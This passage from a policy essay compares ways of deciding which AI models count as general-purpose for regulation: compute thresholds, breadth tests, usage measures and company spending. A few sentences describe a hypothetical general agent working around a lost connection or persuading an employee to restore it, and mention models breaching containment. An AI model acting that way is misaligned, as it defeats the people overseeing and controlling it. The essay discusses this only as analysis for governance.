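Wang and colleagues agree that general models are hard to evaluate, but conclude that regulators should mostly regulate something other than these models. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all make decisions about people, so one set of rules on fairness and transparency can cover them. A general model can make such decisions too, but it can also write insecure code or reveal a client's secrets while drafting a contract. A rule that covers all these uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. Regulators then have to base their rules on technical properties such as size and training compute, which makes the rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

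Developers may also find ways around a technical rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. These crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covers. A developer facing a compute threshold could similarly use distillation to stay below it.

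Assigning legal responsibility is also difficult. Courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, so telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. When a second company trains a general model further and builds it into a product, a court may struggle to work out which company caused a fault. Wang and colleagues still think that developers should bear some responsibility, because a few of them control the models that many other companies depend on.

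These arguments are strong against relying on a single model-level rule to prevent every kind of harm, but weaker against a duty to share information. A hospital that buys a scheduling assistant cannot easily find out what the developer of the underlying model knows about the model's failures. The developer can share that knowledge without knowing anything about hospitals, since the hospital understands how it uses the assistant.

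A generality test can also correct some errors in a technical rule. Wang and colleagues warn that compute thresholds could cover harmless climate models, but the EU's systemic risk tier avoids this by excluding narrow models of any size.

They would accept technical triggers as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself.
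- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They think the risk of catastrophe could justify such a trigger, because a regulator cannot wait for the harm to occur. None of the three conditions requires a model to be general.

### Narrow models with dangerous abilities

Facial recognition has narrow competence, since it only analyses faces. Wang and colleagues note that some state and local governments have nevertheless banned it. Supporters of these bans worry about mass surveillance, wrongful arrests and the targeting of marginalized communities. A law that covered only general models would not apply to facial recognition.

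Wang and colleagues also suggest requiring image generators to block fake intimate pictures of real people. This rule is based on a specific ability, so it makes sense both for a chatbot that can generate images and for a program that only generates images.

AI could increase biological risk by making it easier for people without training to cause harm, or by helping to discover pathogens more dangerous than any that exist. A broad chatbot seems more relevant to the first threat, because beginners need explanations in ordinary language. A model trained only on biological data might matter more for the second, even if it can do little else. A regulator that ranked the two models by breadth would scrutinize the chatbot more, even though the biological model might contribute to the worse outcome. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the risk depends partly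 on how well governments control access to these.

Some thresholds already depend on one ability. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra read an outside investigation as showing that it already had. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

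The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that regulators should focus on AI that improves itself in a closed loop, which he considers a more tractable target than compute or superintelligence. He does not think automating individual research tasks closes the loop, because people would still do the work that is hard to specify. A regulator would therefore have to decide how little human involvement there must be for the loop to count as closed.

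Rules for specific abilities cover only the abilities that someone thought of in advance. The developer of a biological model knows roughly which dangers to look for, but a general model may have a dangerous ability in a subject nobody thought to test. Breadth therefore still affects how widely an evaluator has to search. Some abilities also sound specific but are quite broad. To automate AI research, for example, a system has to write code, plan experiments and interpret results.

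### Breadth combined with capability and autonomy

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A program that beats every human at Go is highly capable but narrow, while a chatbot that needs approval for every step is general but not autonomous. Aguirre thinks a system with all three, at the level of the most capable people or above, could replace people completely and would be very hard to control.

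Breadth plausibly makes an autonomous system harder to control. A narrow trading program that loses its connection to the market stops trading. A general agent with the same goal might write software to get around the problem or persuade an employee to restore the connection.

Aguirre wants developers of systems with all three properties to face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not careless, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. The most capable systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before development and deployment, and specialized ones would face lighter oversight. In a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on "Tool AI", a name for AI that people can control, Aguirre counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic.

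A rule based on this combination has to set a minimum for each property, because an average can hide a low score. Suppose a regulator scores two systems out of 10:

| Property | Armed drone | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 10 | 7 |
| Capability at its tasks | 9 | 7 |
| Generality | 2 | 7 |
| Mean | 7 | 7 |

If the rule requires at least 6 for every property, it covers only the office agent. This fits Aguirre's concern about systems that could replace people or escape their control, but it leaves out the drone, which can still kill someone. It would also treat a narrow biological model more lightly, so a government that adopted it would need other rules for specialized dangers.

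Autonomy is also hard to assign to a model, because the same model can wait for approval in one product and work for hours without it in another. A regulator would have to judge either what each product allows or how independently the model could act if a customer let it.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that uses parts of this approach. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. The first part of the definition combines generality with capability but omits autonomy, while the second does not require generality.

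The bill would also ban any system that has even one of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) names two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both are specific abilities, so a program that could only hack could be illegal under the bill. Reason, which is critical of the bill, points out that the sponsors have said today's models can already do both. If so, the two characteristics would not distinguish a future superintelligence from current leading models.

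An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to Aguirre's combination. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a website about legislation, its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. But the bill defines "advanced" systems as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves another definition.

### What economists conclude from breadth

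Economists treat a technology's breadth of effect as a sign that it will have large consequences, good and bad. *Measuring artificial intelligence* explains that general purpose technologies can bring growth but also make existing jobs and technologies obsolete. Companies may also commit too early to a version that is profitable but worse for society. The usual argument for public funding is weaker for AI because a few firms own many of the patents, and public money could increase their power unless governments also enforce competition and oversee the industry.

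Breadth of effect is a poor guide to how bad an accident could be. *Measuring artificial intelligence* gives nuclear power as an example of an important technology that is not general enough to spread through much of the economy. A regulator who ranked technologies by breadth would therefore put nuclear reactors well below electric motors. But Wang and colleagues use nuclear power as an example of a technology that needs its own strict rules, because a meltdown can do severe and irreversible damage.

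### Which duties follow from generality?

Generality is a good reason for some duties but not for others.

| Duty | Main reason for it | Does it make sense for a narrow model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell other companies what the model can do and where it fails | Generality | Yes, but there is less to tell |
| Search for abilities that nobody intended | Generality | Yes, but in fewer subjects |
| Have a copyright policy and describe the training content | Training data | Yes, if the data include protected work |
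| Protect the model against theft | Capability | Yes, if the model could do serious harm |
| Reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Capability | Yes, if the model could do serious harm |
| Limit the system's access and provide a way to stop it | Autonomy | Yes, if the system acts without supervision |

The duty to inform other companies is the most closely linked to generality, because the developer of a general model can't foresee every product its customers will build. By contrast, a music generator trained on other people's songs raises copyright questions even if it can do nothing else.

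The AI Act divides its duties similarly between the general-purpose class and the systemic risk tier. But the tier leaves out narrow models, so if a specialized biological model had a dangerous ability, the tier would not require its developer to test for it or protect the model against theft.

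## How do the measures classify the same cases, and can they be combined?

### What makes a good trigger?

Thresholds are common in other areas of law. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and the EU's strictest rules for online platforms start at 45 million monthly users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, examines how to choose thresholds for AI.

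Their main advice is to start from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees, while one meant to prevent misuse can test models for the dangerous ability. They then consider when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because few companies may comply if each decides for itself whether a rule applies, as an earlier AI policy in New York suggested.

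Burden and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, wanted a test that follows the AI Act's definition, is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, and stays relevant for about two years. These considerations, together with cost, suggest seven criteria:

- **Closeness:** how directly the trigger measures the property that the law names
- **Timing:** whether the result is available before release
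- **Cost:** how much work the measurement takes
- **Verifiability:** whether outsiders can check the result
- **Resistance to gaming:** how hard it is for a developer to change the result without changing the property
- **Legal certainty:** whether a developer can predict the result
- **Upkeep:** how long the trigger works without revision

The table rates five measures for deciding whether a model belongs to the EU's general-purpose class. The ratings are judgements, and they would change with the purpose. Reach, for example, would rate much higher in a rule about small harms to large numbers of people.

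| Criterion | Patents or spillovers | Concentration of use | Reach | Training compute | Tested breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Timing | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Low cost | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Verifiability | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Resistance to gaming | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Legal certainty | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
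| Low upkeep | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |

Only a breadth test directly measures what a model can do. Wide use is some evidence of wide ability, and compute tends to rise with ability within a family of models. Reach counts people regardless of what they use the model for. Patents and spillovers describe a whole technology rather than a single model.

The measures become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training begins. A breadth test requires a finished model, so its results come early enough for duties that begin at release but too late for rules about training. Reach and concentration of use can be measured only once the system has customers, and patents and spillovers can take years to appear.

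The measures differ in how much work they require. Compute takes little extra work because developers already calculate it for their budgets. A breadth test requires thousands of questions and a supply of new ones. Measuring concentration of use requires sorting conversations by subject, and measuring reach requires monthly reports from hundreds of companies. Patent and productivity data are mostly public but slow to analyse.

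The measures differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can count patent citations again, and a regulator can repeat a breadth test. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had no independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed all their relevant training runs. A regulator can still compare two estimates of compute, or reports of reach from several companies. Concentration of use is harder to check because it depends on private conversations that outsiders can't read.

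The measures differ in how easily a developer can game them. A single developer has little influence over which patents other inventors cite, but it can easily change its concentration score by merging two classes or leaving out a product. To lower its reach, it would have to turn away or hide customers. It can also reduce compute through distillation or make a model fail a breadth test on purpose, but both carry some risk of a worse product or reputation.

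**Legal certainty.** Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) welcomed the 10^23 FLOP threshold as "a line in the sand", although the European Commission's *General FAQ* says assessment must be case by case. Reach is a simple count, but when it crosses a threshold depends on customers. A developer can't be sure of a breadth score until the test is over. Developers would be even less certain under a relative standard, because a rival's new release could change a model's status. The standard in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Concentration scores vary with the week and the choice of classes, and economists have no agreed threshold for patents or spillovers.

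Compute thresholds need the most upkeep, because both the threshold and the definition of what counts as compute can become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and what to count if a model keeps learning after release. Breadth tests need new questions, and lists of sectors or patent classes need occasional revision. A threshold of a million users doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve.

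### Six cases

The following cases use figures from real models and the Commission's examples where possible. The usage figures and the last two models are invented.

- **A weather model** took 10^24 FLOP to train. About 12,000 EU businesses use it, spread evenly across farming, shipping, aviation, energy and insurance.
- **LLaMA-3.1-405B** took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its mean ability score is 3.73.
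- **The distilled Qwen model** with 14 billion parameters took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP before distillation and scores 4.13.
- **An image generator** took 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. About 15,000 EU businesses use it, with 70 per cent of use in the arts, 20 per cent in advertising and 10 per cent in education.
- **An office assistant** runs on a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The model scores 3.2 on its own and 4.2 with web search, a code tool and an hour to work. About 2,000 EU businesses use it, spread evenly across eight sectors.
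- **A legal model** is a general model that another company has trained further on contracts, using 1 per cent of the original compute. Its only customers are 400 law firms.

The table treats each measure as if it alone decided whether a model was general-purpose. For compute, it uses the Commission's criterion, which combines 10^23 FLOP with the ability to generate certain outputs. The breadth test requires a mean score of 3.5, and the concentration index requires at least 0.7, a threshold invented for this comparison. The reach measure requires 10,000 business users, a figure from Annex XIII that the Act uses to assess systemic risk rather than generality.

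| Case | Patents or spillovers | Concentration of use | Reach | Training compute | Tested breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | No answer | General | General | Not general | Not general |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No answer | No answer | No answer | General | General |
| Distilled Qwen | No answer | No answer | No answer | General | General |
| Image generator | No answer | Not general | General | General | No answer |
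| Office assistant | No answer | General | Not general | Not general | Depends on tools |
| Legal model | No answer | Not general | Not general | General, as a version of the original | General |

Patents and spillovers cannot be used to classify any of the six cases, because neither measure can separate one model's effects from those of AI as a whole. Reach and concentration of use could not be used on the day of release either.

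The weather model has a concentration index of 0.8 because many industries want the same forecast. Its compute is ten times the threshold, so it fails the Commission's criterion only because it doesn't generate language or turn text into images. If its developer trained it to add a written summary to each forecast, it would meet the criterion. The breadth test would still exclude it because it couldn't take instructions for new tasks.

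Compute and the breadth test give the same result on whether LLaMA and the distilled Qwen are general-purpose, and differ only on which model is stronger. Neither concentration of use nor reach can be used to classify them, because anyone can download these models and their developers have no complete record of use.

The image generator barely exceeds the compute threshold, and its concentration index is 0.46. The breadth test cannot classify it because the test's questions were written for language models. An image generator could perhaps draw the solution to a puzzle, but a regulator would still have to decide whether drawing a logo, a map and a cartoon counts as one task or three.

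The measures disagree about the office assistant because of what happens after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. They also doubt that dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. The assistant's model passes the breadth test only if the regulator lets it use its usual tools.

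### When does a modified model count as new?

Under the Commission's one-third rule, the legal model is still a version of the original, because the extra training used only 1 per cent of the original compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. They would compare its ability scores before and after the change and add up the differences across the four domains of the breadth test:

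Distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose the original scores 4.4, 4.3, 4.1 and 4.2, and the legal model scores 4.6, 4.5, 4.1 and 4.0. The distance between them is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.6. If the company later raises the first two scores by another 0.2 each, the distance from the original becomes 1.0. As long as the regulator always compares the result with the original, a company can't hide a large change by making it in small steps.

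Two models with the same ability scores can still give different answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a second measure, which compares the answers question by question and adjusts for chance. In a simplified example, both models get 70 per cent of a set of four-option questions right, and they choose the same option on 80 per cent. If their choices were independent, they would agree on:

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓) = 0.52

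The adjusted agreement is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure can reveal a narrow change, such as a new skill at tax law, but it depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability scores because the Act is concerned with a wide range of tasks.

They are also cautious about using compute to estimate how much a model has changed, because removing an ability is much easier than adding one. A company can also alter a model without training it, by storing its parameters less precisely. This uses almost no compute, so the one-third rule would not apply even if the model became noticeably worse at some tasks. The researchers propose applying each common kind of modification to several models at different strengths and measuring the distance each time. If compute or some other simple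 figure reliably predicted the distance, regulators could use that figure instead of measuring the distance directly. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

### A staged design

Compute and tested breadth have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a regulator should not use training compute alone, but that it may work as an inexpensive initial filter. A staged design for the general-purpose class could work as follows:

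1. **Screening.** The developer estimates the model's compute before training. If the model will exceed the threshold and produce the listed outputs, the regulator presumes that it is general.
2. **Testing.** The developer can use a breadth test to rebut the presumption. The regulator can also test a model below the threshold if it suspects that the model is general.
3. **Monitoring.** After release, companies report how many people use the model and for what kinds of work. If a model below the threshold spreads to many occupations, the regulator tests it. Every few years, spillover studies help the regulator see which industries AI is changing, and whether the screen covers the models that those industries rely on.

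This example uses invented rates to show how two stages change the errors. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 200 are general and 800 are narrow. The screen flags 95 per cent of the general models and 30 per cent of the narrow ones. The breadth test classifies 90 per cent of general models and 5 per cent of narrow ones as general.

The screen catches 190 general models and 240 narrow ones. If all 430 then take the breadth test, 171 general models and 12 narrow ones remain in the class. As shares of each group, the errors are:

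General models missed = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 14.5 per cent, or 29 models

Narrow models caught = 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 per cent, or 12 models

| Rule | Breadth tests | Narrow models wrongly caught | General models wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 240 | 10 |
| Breadth test alone | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| A model must meet both | 430 | 12 | 29 |
| A model can meet either | 570 | 268 | 1 |
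| Compute, with rebuttal by narrow models only | 240 | 12 | 10 |

Requiring both measures greatly reduces the number of narrow models caught, but misses a larger number of general models than either measure alone. The rebuttal rule avoids these extra misses if only developers of narrow models ask for a test. In practice, some developers of general models would ask for one too. If all 190 did, the test would miss 19 of their models, bringing the total missed back to 29. A regulator could discourage weak challenges by making developers pay for tests they lose.

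The screen should also err on the side of catching too many models, because a later test can clear a narrow model, but a general model that the screen misses is never tested. Suppose a lower compute threshold caught 99 per cent of general models and 60 per cent of narrow ones. The test would then be given to 678 models, and after testing, 24 narrow models would be wrongly classified as general and 22 general models would have been missed.

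These calculations assume, perhaps optimistically, that the breadth test is as accurate on models the screen catches as on other models. Narrow models caught by the screen can generate text or images, so they may be harder to distinguish from general ones. If the test wrongly classified 15 per cent of them as general, the original design would catch 36 narrow models instead of 12.

Of the six cases, the screen would exclude only the weather model at the start. LLaMA and Qwen would stay in the class, as would the image generator unless someone developed a suitable test. The legal model would still count as a version of the original. The office assistant would fall outside the class at first, but its use across eight sectors would be a reason to test it with its usual tools.

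Usage data are especially helpful for finding general models that fall below the screen. In the example, only ten of the 570 models below the screen are general, so a random sample of 50 would include fewer than one on average. Testing the models that people use for many kinds of work should find more.

The systemic risk tier may need a different combination. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, though safety benchmarks are still in development.

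### Costs, uncertainty and staff

Small developers might find the tests expensive. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that rules for the most compute-intensive models would automatically exempt smaller developers, because those models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This argument doesn't apply to the general-purpose class, because many small companies can afford 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000 at the same price per FLOP.

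Under the rebuttal rule, these companies could accept the class's duties or take the test. A regulator could reduce the cost by supplying the questions and running the test itself. Companies that modify an existing model could reuse the original's results and test only for changes.

Another objection is that developers need to know their duties before they can take the test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the duties apply from the start of the main training run. A developer that learned a year later that its model was general might no longer have the necessary records. The regulator could therefore ask every developer that expects to exceed the screen to keep records from the beginning, but require publication only if the model stays in the class. A developer whose model fell below the screen would have had no warning, so it should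 get time to comply.

The regulator's staffing may be the tightest constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. With 430 tests a year, each person would have to handle about 12.

The same office also has more urgent work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Act's independent experts have helped the office question OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Few people would want it to delay that work to decide whether a music generator is general. Developers or independent testers could run most of the breadth tests, and the office could repeat a random tenth of them, which is 43 tests, or about one per staff member. The chance of a repeat would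 discourage cheating.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating large developers as companies. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution.

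A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do. The regulator also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models. The company's duties could cover risks that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of a training method or sabotage by an employee. They could also cover two models that are more dangerous together, such as a capable agent and a weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge.

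A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that so few companies could be at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Another objection is that small developers may also build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest companies would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

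Bommasani and colleagues are wary of thresholds that depend on general properties of a company. They point out that DeepSeek built influential models despite its small size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by number of employees, while a large company in another industry could fall under the rule merely because it was experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids the last two problems by counting only spending on AI, but it could still miss a company like DeepSeek.

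It also leaves generality in the law, because the sample text covers only research meant to produce models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks". The definition would cause fewer disputes, since a company that spends $1 billion on such research would struggle to claim that it is only building a transcription tool. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers, which would similarly require someone to decide which developers count as frontier.

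A company-based trigger suits the duties of the systemic risk tier better than those of the general-purpose class, because companies that build on a model need to know its weaknesses whether its developer spent $1 billion or $1 million. For the heavier systemic risk duties, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a possible intermediate step: a company that trains even one model above 10^26 FLOP would take on duties for all its risky activities. The rule would cover its smaller models too, including any distilled from the large one.
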